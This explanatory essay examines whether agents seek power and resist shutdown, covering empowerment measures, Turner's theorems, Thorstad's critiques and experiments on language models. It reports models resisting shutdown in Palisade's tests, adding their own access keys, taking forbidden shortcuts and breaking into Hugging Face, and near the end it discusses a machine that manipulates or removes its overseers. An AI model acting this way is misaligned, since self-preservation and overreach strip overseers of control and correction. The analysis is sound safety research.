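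Empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a grid that has a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box but can't sense it, every cell gives it the same control. If it can also sense where the box is, it has more control near the box, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places and the agent can tell those outcomes apart.

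An agent's control also depends on how many steps ahead we measure it. If we measure two steps ahead, a robot in the three-door world loses control whichever door it takes. With one step, the robot has 1.58 bits of control at the start, where it can reach three rooms, and 2 bits behind the right-hand door, where it can reach four end states. Taking that door increases its control, so a world that had no agents on a literal reading of the expansion definition can have one when we measure only one step ahead.

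A short horizon can hide important differences. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent locked in a small room can have as much one-step control as an agent in an open field. But if the horizon is long enough for the agent to get from any square to any other, every square gives it the same control. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) reports that researchers must choose the horizon, the step length and the amount of noise separately for each task, and offers no better method than trial and error.

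### Seven ways of being off

In the original three-door world, the shutdown door leads to one end state, the left door to two and the right door to four. If the robot also chooses one of seven coloured lights to leave on when it switches itself off, and we count each colour as a different end state, the shutdown door leads to seven end states and there are thirteen in all.

The robot starts with $\log_2 13\approx3.70$ bits of control. If it goes through the shutdown door, it keeps 2.81 bits, more than it would keep through either of the other doors. A robot that maximizes control will therefore switch itself off. Most robots that maximize utility will do the same if they are fully patient and their rewards for the thirteen end states are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, because the best end state is behind the shutdown door with probability 7/13.

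The result depends on whether the robot can choose the colour and whether its rewards depend on it:

| What is behind the shutdown door | Control there | POWER there | Chance that this door is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One off state | 0 bits | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| Seven colours, and the robot chooses | 2.81 bits | 7/8 | 7/13 |
| Seven colours, and chance decides | 0 bits | 1/2 | about 3% |
| Seven colours, the robot chooses, but all have the same reward | 2.81 bits | 1/2 | 1/7 |

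If chance decides the colour, there are still seven off states, but the robot has no control over which one it gets. Splitting a state in this way doesn't increase empowerment. It also makes the door less attractive to robots that care about colour, because they can expect only the average of the seven rewards, which is rarely higher than the best of the six behind the other doors.

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, prove a more general result for agents that can observe the whole state. Features that an agent can't affect, and that make no difference to what it can do, contribute nothing to its empowerment. Describing the weather or the colour of the walls in more detail therefore doesn't give a robot more control if neither affects what it can do. They also added random noise to what simulated robots observed, and found that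 the robots' learned representations were at least roughly a thousand times more sensitive to the features that mattered for control than to the noise.

The two accounts differ in the last row of the table. If no goal depends on the colour of a light, a utility-based account can give all seven off states the same reward, which produces the same result as having one off state. Empowerment is still 2.81 bits, so anyone who thinks the colours are trivial has to remove them from the list of states.

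### Dreamland

Dreamland is Thorstad's name for the network of harmless states that would reverse the argument that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. An agent there can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state is some internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either of the other rooms. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions.

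Defenders of the original argument could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland. But then we could easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland and teaching AI systems about it. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but points out that it gives up the reasoning behind the original argument. If Dreamland's many states don't make it attractive, the fact that shutdown is only one state doesn't show that agents will avoid it.

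I think defenders can give the second answer if they add a premise about goals.

The premise is that the goals AI systems are likely to have depend much more on the outside world than on how a machine counts sheep. This is plausible, since people train systems for tasks such as writing programs and moving parcels. But it is a claim about what training produces, and counting states doesn't support it.

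An agent that only maximizes empowerment can't treat the sheep as nearly the same unless somebody merges the states. A Dreamland with 1,000 states offers almost 10 bits of control at every step, compared with 2 bits behind the right door. The agent would therefore go to Dreamland and stay there, just as it would rather control twenty lamps than a city's electricity.

### A log of every action

Another change to the list of states, adding a record of the agent's past actions, can make every state equally powerful. Turner quotes this objection from a forum user called ofer in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* ("MDP" stands for Markov decision process). Suppose a student keeps a blog about everything they do, which nobody reads, and the state includes the blog's contents. Two courses of action that would otherwise lead to the same state now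 lead to different ones, because the blog's contents differ.

Suppose the robot always has four buttons, even when it is off, though many of them do nothing. The state includes a log of every button pressed. Three presses can produce $4\times4\times4=64$ different logs, so the robot can reach 64 states in three steps from any state. If the rewards for all these states are independent and come from the same distribution, every state has the same POWER.

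With the log, the robot also has the same empowerment in every room, $\log_2 64=6$ bits over three steps, including the room where it is off. A robot that maximizes empowerment would then have no reason to avoid the shutdown door. Salge and colleagues describe the same effect in an agent that can sense all its past actions. They call it the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings that know everything and can do everything find no place better than any other.

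Turner accepts the calculation but points out that this log is unusual, because it must keep recording the choices of a robot that has been switched off or blown up, which an ordinary security camera couldn't do. The objector replies that a complicated physical world may contain such a log without anyone adding one. If that world's laws are deterministic and can be run backward, its exact present state usually contains enough information to work out what the agent did.

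Even so, adding a log doesn't change which actions are best if the rewards ignore it. Most reward functions stop favouring any particular kind of action only when the rewards can depend on every detail of the log. Turner agrees that instrumental convergence disappears in that case, but expects the goals people give to machines to have more structure.

### Turner's reply

Turner's main reply is that the way an agent is built determines how its states are described, so we can't choose any description we like. A trained system takes in an observation, such as a camera image or a game screen, and outputs an action, such as a number from 1 to 10 that goes to its motors. The designers decide how to encode both, and these encodings form the interface between the system and its environment. If the next observation depends only on the current observation and the latest action, the interface and the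 way the world works determine the whole Markov decision process.

How many states a system distinguishes is a fact about its encoding, even when we are unsure what that encoding is. In Pac-Man, for example, a critic might say that the state in which a ghost has caught the player is really five googolplex states that look alike to us. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros.) Turner agrees that, if this were true, most reward functions would favour getting caught immediately. But the system's encoding would then have to distinguish five googolplex versions of "game over", and a programmer could give each a different reward. We can check the encoding without running the agent, and it does not distinguish them.

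One commenter objected that this only moves the arbitrary choice to an earlier stage, when designers choose the interface. They could encode Pac-Man with three states: the start, being caught and surviving. Surviving would then offer no more options than being caught. Turner doesn't claim there is one correct interface. To predict what future agents will do, we would combine how the world works with our beliefs about which systems people will build and with which reward functions. Once we specify all of these, no arbitrary choice remains.

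This is a good answer to anyone who invents extra states to change the result. The seven coloured lights matter only if the robot really has them and its encoding distinguishes them, and the same is true of the student's blog. The answer is weaker against Thorstad, who imagines actually giving agents a Dreamland.

### Control without a reward function

Turner's reply is less helpful to a control-based account. An interface determines which differences a system can detect, but not which of them matter. The reward function determines this in a utility-based account, but a control-based account needs another way to determine it.

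An experiment by Ji and colleagues shows how much the description of states can change behaviour. They put a simulated ant in a closed arena with a ball. When they measured the ant's empowerment over all 42 variables, including its joint angles, it walked to the middle of the arena, where it had the most room to move. When they measured its empowerment over only the ball's position, it walked to the ball and used the skills it had learned to kick it in different directions. In both cases the ant had the same body, obeyed the same physics and could observe the same things.

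Ji and colleagues chose the variables themselves because an agent may otherwise gain empowerment from "controllable but meaningless variables". In Crafter, a survival game, they counted the items the agent was carrying but left out its health, hunger and thirst. Full control over health would include the ability to lower it, which they didn't want to encourage. These decisions are sensible, but they depend on the designers' ideas about what is worth controlling.

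Bastankhah and colleagues proved a result that lets us discard some differences between states without using rewards, but only those that don't affect an agent's control. We couldn't use it to discard the coloured lights, the blog or the states of Dreamland, because the agent controls all of them.

### Where the agent ends

The amount of control also depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. The cleaning robot locked in the cupboard has 0 bits of control. If its owner has a key and we count the two as one system, that system can still get the robot into any of the three rooms, so it has 1.58 bits. Drawing the boundary in the wrong place can also make a system seem to have control it lacks, as when Tsiokos treated an outside schedule as a system's own choice.

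Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on choices like these. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of it. Applying each condition requires a further decision:

- Boundary: the physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
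- Source of action: a method for finding agents in causal models, developed by Kenton and colleagues, gives answers that depend on which variables the model contains.
- Goal: a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could count as having the goal of setting it to 20°C, so we need some rule for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- Adaptation: a program that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if adapting means changing how it responds.

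Abel and colleagues call a set of such decisions a reference frame. They describe the decisions as arbitrary, which seems stronger than their argument supports. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but people who use different frames can still agree about whether two trains will collide. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict and explain behaviour. They leave a formal definition of frames and a proof of their claim to later work.

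*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) notes that when we identify agents from the outside, the answer may vary with the observer. It looks instead for a mechanism within a system that initiates the system's actions, which could make the source of action depend less on the observer. But we need a boundary to say which mechanisms are within the system, and the paper treats how a system determines its own boundary as a separate problem.

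### One definition, several predictions

Suppose we accept the expansion definition and agree that the robot facing the three doors is an agent. If there is one off state, it goes right. If it can choose among seven off states, it switches itself off. If its state includes a permanent log of its actions, it has no preference among the doors. On our reading of the definition, it maximizes its control in every case. "Agents seek power" therefore remains true by definition, but we can't use it to predict whether this agent will let itself be switched off.

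To predict that, we would have to know which variables the robot seeks to control, how far ahead it looks and what it treats as part of itself. The simulated ant's code specifies all three. If a system came to seek control as a side effect of training, researchers would have to infer them from its behaviour or internal workings.

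## Testing for agency and for power-seeking separately

We can test whether agents seek power if we first pick out agents by a criterion that doesn't mention gaining control, and then measure whether those agents take more control than their tasks need. A program that books flights needs access to a payment card, so having that access doesn't show that it seeks power. Giving itself access to the company's payroll would be different. Keeping the two steps apart gives four possibilities:

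| | Seeks more control than its task needs | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A booking program that also gives itself access to the payroll | A booking program that books the flights and stops |
| Not an agent | A computer worm that spreads by a fixed rule | A rock that happens to block a pipe |

The expansion definition makes the top right cell empty by definition. A program that books the flights and stops doesn't act to increase its control, so under that definition it isn't an agent and moves to the bottom row. The worm moves to the top row if we count its spreading as acting to increase its control. People who believe in instrumental convergence also expect few capable agents in the top right cell, but because they think most agents would find more control useful. They would be wrong if we found many capable agents there.

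We couldn't use Kapelko's definition for the first step, because it already includes the pursuit of empowerment. Two other proposals avoid this problem.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

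Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it intended 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=70\%$. If it tries to go left, its chance is 30%.

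Now suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, and give it enough trials to learn this. Trying to go left now gives it the 70% chance. If it switches to left, its choice depends on what its actions do, and it passes the test. If it keeps trying to go right, it fails, though we would have to check that it had noticed the change.

A second experiment shows whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake. We hand out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is standing, and change the ice again. A mouse that only wants cheese will stop adapting to the ice, because its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, while a mouse that likes being on the right will keep adapting.

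We could use the same method to find out why a system seeks control. Gallow's milk-delivering agent might pass a cupboard of keys that open a short cut on some days and nothing on its route on others. If it takes the keys only when they open the short cut, it wants them as a means. If it takes them every time, and knows what they open, it probably wants control for its own sake.

The causal test gives some odd results. Levine describes connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they say that a program that has stopped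 learning generally isn't an agent alone, but is one together with its training. Such a program could still be dangerous. If it had learned to copy passwords during training, it might keep copying them after the passwords stopped working, and we would have to put it in the bottom row with the worm.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition but makes agency a matter of degree. On its scale, a thermostat doesn't adapt at all, a language model adapts to what it has read in the current session, and a person can abandon a whole strategy and try another. A language model could therefore pass the test even though its parameters no longer change. For example, we could tell it that the commands for deleting and archiving a file have swapped effects, and see whether it then uses the delete command to archive a file.

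When a person and a robot share a utility function, Kenton and colleagues' test also assigns the decisions of both to a single agent. We then couldn't ask whether the robot had taken control from the person.

If our list of variables leaves out a system's goal but includes a means to it, the method identifies the means as the goal. A researcher who recorded how much money a system had, but not what it spent the money on, could conclude that it wanted money for its own sake.

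### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. They measure how much it helps. For a single decision among $n$ actions, the score is

$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(a\mid s)\big]-\log\frac1n$$

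Here $p(a\mid s)$ is the probability we predict for action $a$ in situation $s$ if we assume the system pursues a certain goal with a certain degree of success and is otherwise as random as possible. We average over what the system actually does. We choose the degree of success that gives the best predictions, then subtract the score we would get by guessing at random.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction assigns a probability of 0.8 to going toward the cheese, and its average score, using natural logarithms, is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2\approx-0.50$. Guessing at random scores $\ln\frac12\approx-0.69$. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference between these scores, about 0.19. It would be about 0.69, the highest possible value, if the mouse always went toward the cheese, and 0 if it chose at random.

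This score is 0 for any goal that a system can't affect, so the system needs some control to count as goal-directed, but it doesn't have to seek or gain more.

A thermostat would get a high score, because the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature predicts very well when it will turn on the heating. Under the causal test, however, the thermostat doesn't count as an agent. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets 0.69, the same as one that always runs toward it, because the score doesn't distinguish pursuing something from avoiding it.

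Agents with easy goals can seem less agentic than they are. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to reach a goal region on a small grid while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the region from one square to four, the best policy's agency score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more behaviors would now do well, which made success weaker evidence of a goal. The score can also change when a system's circumstances change, because it covers only the situations in which we have seen the system act.

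They also prove a theorem that makes power-seeking harder to diagnose. If a system's actions affect a target only through certain other variables, the system will appear at least as goal-directed toward those variables as toward the target. Suppose a program can finish its task only by first getting an administrator's password. Its behaviour may then be as strong evidence that its goal is to get the password as that its goal is to finish the task. We would need an experiment like the one with the keys to tell which it pursues for its own sake.

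### When every behaviour maximizes something

The utility-based account has a triviality problem of its own. Whatever a system does, there is a utility function that gives 1 to doing exactly that and 0 to doing anything else. If the cleaning robot only ever goes back and forth between the hall and the kitchen, we can say that it is maximizing a utility function that rewards going back and forth. If it locks itself in the cupboard tomorrow, we can say that its utility function rewarded going back and forth until tomorrow and then locking itself in.

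If we allow every utility function, knowing that something is a utility maximizer barely helps us predict what it will do next. The account then has the opposite problem from the expansion definition. It counts almost anything as an agent and leaves open whether agents seek power.

The main reply is to limit which utility functions count. MacDermott and colleagues consider only goals about a chosen set of variables that excludes the system's own actions. They also mention penalizing complicated utility functions as another possibility.

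Suppose the first limit applies, so the cleaning robot's rewards may depend only on which room it is in. If either the hall or the kitchen has a higher reward than the other, the robot shouldn't keep leaving that room. If the rewards are equal, it has no reason to prefer going back and forth to staying where it is. No goal of this kind would lead us to expect the robot to go back and forth, so seeing it do so would be evidence that it isn't pursuing one.

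This is a good reply, but it requires someone to choose the variables, as with the description of states. It may also rule out goals that a system really has. For example, Gallow's agent Sia might care about calculating digits of pi, which is something Sia does, not a result it brings about.

Even with a limited set of goals, we may be unable to tell a strange goal from a false belief because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour can fit many combinations of the two. A drone that sets down a pizza on a highway might want the pizza to be there, or its map might wrongly show the highway as the customer's address. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that helps when we already know the goal. If an agent responds well enough to a large enough range of changes in its environment, we can work out from its choices which things it believes cause which others. When we know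 neither the goal nor the beliefs, we need further assumptions.

### How much control language models use

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a way to estimate control from the text that a model reads and writes as it works. The method uses a neural network to recognize when different descriptions refer to the same state, then estimates how much information the model's actions carry about later states.

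Unlike the original measure, their measure, effective empowerment, depends on how the model actually behaves. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* shows how large the difference can be with the example of an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent uses all 100 equally often, its actions carry only about 0.08 bits of information about the result. But its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could choose between the two results equally often.

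Song and colleagues found that models with more effective empowerment usually did better at their tasks. In a grid puzzle, models that reasoned step by step had 0.19 bits of effective empowerment, compared with 0.01 for models that didn't. In three of four groups of web-browsing tasks, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward ranged from 0.83 to 0.94.

In one experiment, they removed the automatic login from a simulated shop's administration site. To do its tasks, a model had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, managed this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Entering valid details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.)

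The method therefore identified a moment when the model gained access to much more of the site, without anyone having to specify beforehand that logging in was important. But the model had to log in to do its job. The number of bits doesn't show whether a model gained control because its task required it or because it sought control for its own sake, and Song and colleagues say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean power-seeking.

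A model can also get a high score by making mistakes. One model strayed to outside websites, including the real Reddit, in about 40% of its runs on a simulated copy of Reddit. This raised its estimated empowerment but didn't help with its tasks. In a customer-service test, small models made up invalid commands that produced many different error messages, which the method also counted as control.

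To use such estimates in the second step, we would have to compare the control a model gained with the least it could have gained while still finishing the task.

### Whether language models take more than they need

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) makes this kind of comparison, though not in bits. It puts language models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and specifies the minimum access and resources each task requires. One task is to set up secure remote login. If the model also adds its own key so it can get back in later, it has taken more than the task requires.

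The researchers tested seven models on a total of 2,800 tasks under four conditions, including some in which they threatened to terminate the model if it passed too few tests. Other language models judged the records, and the researchers used human labels to correct for the judges' errors. The corrected estimates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. When the researchers explicitly prompted a model to seek power, the judges detected it every time, so the low rates are probably not due to the judges missing obvious cases.

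These results suggest that current models, if they are agents at all, usually belong in the top right cell of the table on ordinary administrative tasks. Azarm and colleagues don't test for agency separately. Their measure distinguishes extra control from necessary control, but it doesn't show why a model took the extra control. They chose tasks in which more power might seem useful, so a model could take it because it misjudged what the task required.

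*Human Values Matter* (2026), which studies simulated communities of language-model agents, distinguishes power-seeking from self-preservation by what an agent needs for short-term survival. It classifies an agent as seeking power if it attacks others when it already has enough resources, and as only preserving itself if it attacks to get the minimum it needs. The rule is clear, but it would count saving for next year as power-seeking even if the agent would need the savings to survive.

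*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closer to testing the motive. Each of its seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving another team's credits without approval to keep a service running. The study varies the conditions one at a time. In two of the eight versions, the model has permission to take the shortcut, but the shortcut helps with the task in only one of them. This is the same comparison as the one between keys that open a shortcut and keys that don't.

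Ten models did each version of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut or did something similar in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs. Their rate was 17%, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that only a forbidden shortcut would complete the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

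The large rise suggests that models mostly took the shortcut to finish the task. A model that wanted the other team's credits for their own sake would have had a reason to take them even when the official procedure worked. But the rise doesn't rule out a weak desire for control in some models. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues apply their label to the action without assuming a cause.

Low rates can still matter when a model does many tasks. A model that took extra control in 5% of its tasks, independently each time, would have about a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 50 tasks.

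In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Levine notes that another agent had given them the goal they were pursuing. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, which is much narrower than a general drive for control.

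Other researchers study what models write when asked about such situations. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 versions of one small language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its later training. They gave each version the 76 tasks in a benchmark called InstrumentalEval, which cover subjects such as a model evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second model judged whether each answer contained power-seeking or similar reasoning.

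| Stage of training | Share of answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of answers, one marked as better | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of learning from rewards for answers that a program can check | 46.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

A different judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The benchmark doesn't separate control that a task requires from extra control, and an answer that contains such reasoning doesn't show that the model has the corresponding goal. But when one model answered the same questions, the rate fell by about three-quarters between the peak and the final version, which nobody could have predicted from the meaning of the word "agent".

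## Arguments that agents will resist shutdown

A system that is off can do nothing until somebody turns it on again. People have used this fact in three arguments that agents will resist shutdown. We can call these the definitional, counting and means-end arguments.

The definitional argument uses the expansion definition, on which an agent acts to increase its control over reachable states. A system that is off has 0 bits of control, the lowest possible amount. An agent will therefore avoid shutdown, regardless of its task or who asks it to stop.

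Even if we accept the definition, this conclusion is too strong. The delivery robot that valued each bit of control at only 0.01 points met the definition, but it would give up 2.81 bits to earn one point for obeying its owner. Shutdown can also be temporary. A robot with a worn battery might reach only three rooms (1.58 bits), but eight rooms (3 bits) after its owner has turned it off for an hour to fit a new battery. The robot will resist if it measures its control over the next ten minutes, but not if it measures its control over the next day. The argument therefore works only for a system that puts control above everything else and has nothing to gain from being off for a while.

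The counting argument relies on the theorems about reward functions. Being off is usually a single state with no way out, so most ways of assigning rewards to states make some other state better. To predict an agent's behaviour from this, we have to assume that training picks goals in roughly the same way. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an attempt by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar to bring the argument closer to real training. Many reward functions would produce perfect behaviour in the states an agent visits during training but differ about other states. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these functions. Suppose it can then either shut down or stay indefinitely in one of nine other states, in a new situation where all of these states are new to it. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the nine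 gives a function that fits the training equally well, so, ties aside, at most one in ten of the functions will lead a sufficiently patient agent to shut down.

Thorstad thinks this assumption is implausible. Someone who finds an unattended albino snake, having never seen one before, is more likely to leave it alone than to steal it, because they have already learned what stealing is. Similarly, AI models learn general features of situations, which affect what they do in new ones. This seems right about current language models, though it leaves open what a particular model has learned about shutdown.

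The means-end argument is the simplest. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument requires only that the system has something left to do, understands that it can't do it while off, and cares about it more than about the request to stop. It doesn't assume that the system desires control or that its goals were chosen at random.

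Elliott Thornley has proved a precise version of the claim that agents will resist shutdown, which Thorstad describes. An agent can prevent people from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. Given six assumptions about its preferences, the agent will reliably prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen while it stays on to what it expects after shutdown, and will reliably press the button itself if it has the opposite preference. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

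Thorstad replies that what an agent prefers can depend on whether anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it on the pavement, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can likewise change a machine's preferences, both by giving it evidence that carrying on might do harm and by making carrying on disobedient, which the machine may dislike. Machines may still refuse to comply, but the argument that they will resist needs a premise about how much they care about what people ask.

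| Argument | What it assumes about a system | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | It puts control above everything else, and being off leaves it with less control than the alternatives | Nothing, because a system that accepts shutdown is not an agent |
| Counting | Its goal is no more likely to favour being off than any other lasting state | Trained systems with many different goals usually accept shutdown |
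| Means-end | It has something left to do and cares about it more than about the request | It stops when asked halfway through a task, or resists just as much with nothing left to do |

### Avoiding death without a penalty for dying

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes a simulation that shows the mechanism behind the definitional argument. The agent lives in a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. It can walk, climb one block at a time, and pick up, place or destroy blocks. Each turn, for each of its twelve possible actions, it simulates 1,000 random sequences of fifteen further actions and counts the different places where they end. It then takes the action with the highest count. Because the world is deterministic, the logarithm of the count estimates the agent's empowerment.

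In one experiment by Salge and colleagues, a stream of lava divided the world in two. An agent next to lava dies, and its commands no longer move it. The agent got no reward for staying alive and no penalty for dying, but it never touched the lava. If an action would kill it, all 1,000 action sequences end in the same place, which gives 0 bits. In another of their worlds, a living agent could reach about 60 places, or 5.9 bits.

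The agent also usually built a bridge. It took a block from a safe distance away, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side, though nobody had given it the goal of crossing. Each step increased the number of places it could reach. In a third experiment, the lava gradually spread over the surface, and chance differences in sampling led agents to different solutions. One ended up on an island, another in underground tunnels, and another behind a dam and a trench.

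These experiments show that a system can avoid death without having survival as a separate goal. But they don't show how common such systems are, because Salge and colleagues built this one to maximize control. In the same world, an agent whose only goal was to touch the lava would walk into it.

The method also complicates the definitional argument by counting places the agent will never choose to go. For one agent that couldn't climb, the count included all the places it could reach by digging down, even though it stayed on the surface because it couldn't have climbed back up. A shutdown option is counted in the same way. In the three-door world, the shutdown door raises the robot's control at the start from $\log_2 6\approx2.58$ bits to $\log_2 7\approx2.81$. A robot that tried to maximize its control would therefore try to keep its own off switch working, provided that nobody else could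 use it.

### When a system accepts shutdown

Suppose a program is halfway through writing a report when its user asks it to shut down, and it does so at once. On the strict version of the expansion definition, the program wasn't an agent, because it gave up all its control when it could have kept some. If agency comes in degrees, the program was only partly an agent. Either way, its compliance doesn't refute the claim that agents resist shutdown, and neither would the compliance of every machine ever built.

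The program's compliance is evidence only against the separate claim that this program is an agent. Resistance would support that claim less strongly than compliance undermines it, because the program may have resisted only to finish the report.

Under the counting argument, a system's compliance with shutdown is evidence against the prediction that agents will resist it, but a single case is weak evidence because the argument is about most goals and allows exceptions. If nearly all systems trained for a wide range of tasks complied, we would have good reason to think the argument is wrong about how training produces goals.

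The means-end argument makes a prediction about this program in particular. If the program had a report to finish and knew that it couldn't finish it while off, its compliance shows that it didn't rank the report above the request. Defenders of the argument could reply that the program had some other goal, such as obedience, that shutdown served better. That reply would make their argument as hard to refute as the definition, unless they say what the system's goals are before the test, or change the goals and see whether its behaviour changes too.

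### Where shutdown belongs in the argument about risk

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad objects to using resistance to shutdown as evidence that AI systems will seize power. The argument first has to establish that AI systems are likely to pursue enough power to disempower humanity. Only then is the claim that they would resist shutdown useful, as a reply to the objection that we could simply switch them off. That claim concerns systems that are already pursuing catastrophic goals, so it gives us no reason to think that there will be any.

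Turner and colleagues go further and conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they don't argue for this at length. One could argue that people control the off switch, so a system has to take control away from people to stay on. Thorstad accepts that this would connect the two claims if the system thought that disempowering humanity was necessary to prevent shutdown. For most systems, though, staying on this way would take extraordinary resources. A program can resist shutdown without trying to take over anything, for example by ignoring one shutdown request to finish a report.

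The objection also applies to the definitional argument, though in a different way, because the expansion definition implies both that agents seek power and that they avoid shutdown. Neither conclusion is therefore independent evidence for the other.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad applies the point about agents with several goals to shutdown. Staying on might help a system achieve one of its goals but cause a catastrophe that would ruin several others, which would give the system a reason to shut down.

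### Human override as a cost

Clark treats people's power to override a machine as a cost that almost any goal has to bear. Suppose a machine would earn 100 points on average if nobody ever intervened. If there is a 10% chance that people will intervene, and this would cost it 40 points on average, it can expect to earn 96. In symbols, it expects

$$X^*-vL$$

where $X^*$ is what it would earn without interventions, $v$ is the probability of an intervention and $L$ is the average loss from one. The subtraction is the same whether the points are for curing diseases or for counting sand.

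Clark claims that, other things equal, the machine would do better if people were less likely to intervene. The claim applies to goals that take time, require the machine to keep running, and could in principle be achieved without human beings existing and doing well. It also assumes that the machine gives interventions no credit for correcting its mistakes. Clark admits that these conditions make the claim "nearly analytic". If every intervention is a loss on average, it hardly needs proof that more interventions mean more loss. But unlike with the expansion definition, we can check whether a given machine meets these conditions without first watching whether it seeks power.

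The condition about mistakes matters most. If the average intervention sets the machine back 40 points but prevents errors that would have set it back 60, a 10% chance of intervention raises the machine's expected total from 100 to 102. The machine then has a reason to keep its overseers, even if it is certain of its goal.

Clark also concedes to Gallow that if we know the direction of an effect but not its size, we can identify an incentive but can't predict behavior. In the first example, a machine would gain only 4 points by making sure nobody ever intervened. If that took 5 points' worth of effort, it would do better to comply. An attempt could also fail and provoke a harsher intervention. Clark lists four things a machine might do about the threat of an override: comply, make itself indispensable, influence its overseers, or remove them. We can't predict which the machine will choose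 without estimates of the effort, risks and chances of success. This is a large concession, since people who worry about shutdown resistance usually want to know what machines will do.

Clark's more original claim is that a machine with benevolent goals might still manipulate its overseers into never using their override, even though it can't help people flourish by getting rid of them. Clark guesses that about 20,000 people at AI companies and regulators have some power to override such a machine, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. Even if the manipulation destroyed all of those people's welfare, total human welfare would fall by only about 2.5 parts in a million, so concern for the total would do little to deter the machine. This result depends on adding up welfare in this way. It doesn't hold if the machine regards manipulation as forbidden, or if losing control over the machine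 is itself a harm to everyone it governs.

### Experiments on language models

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, tested whether language models would allow themselves to be shut down in the middle of a task. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, and partway through, each was told that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

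These models had no instruction to comply and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt their work. When the researchers told them to allow it, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when it was told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

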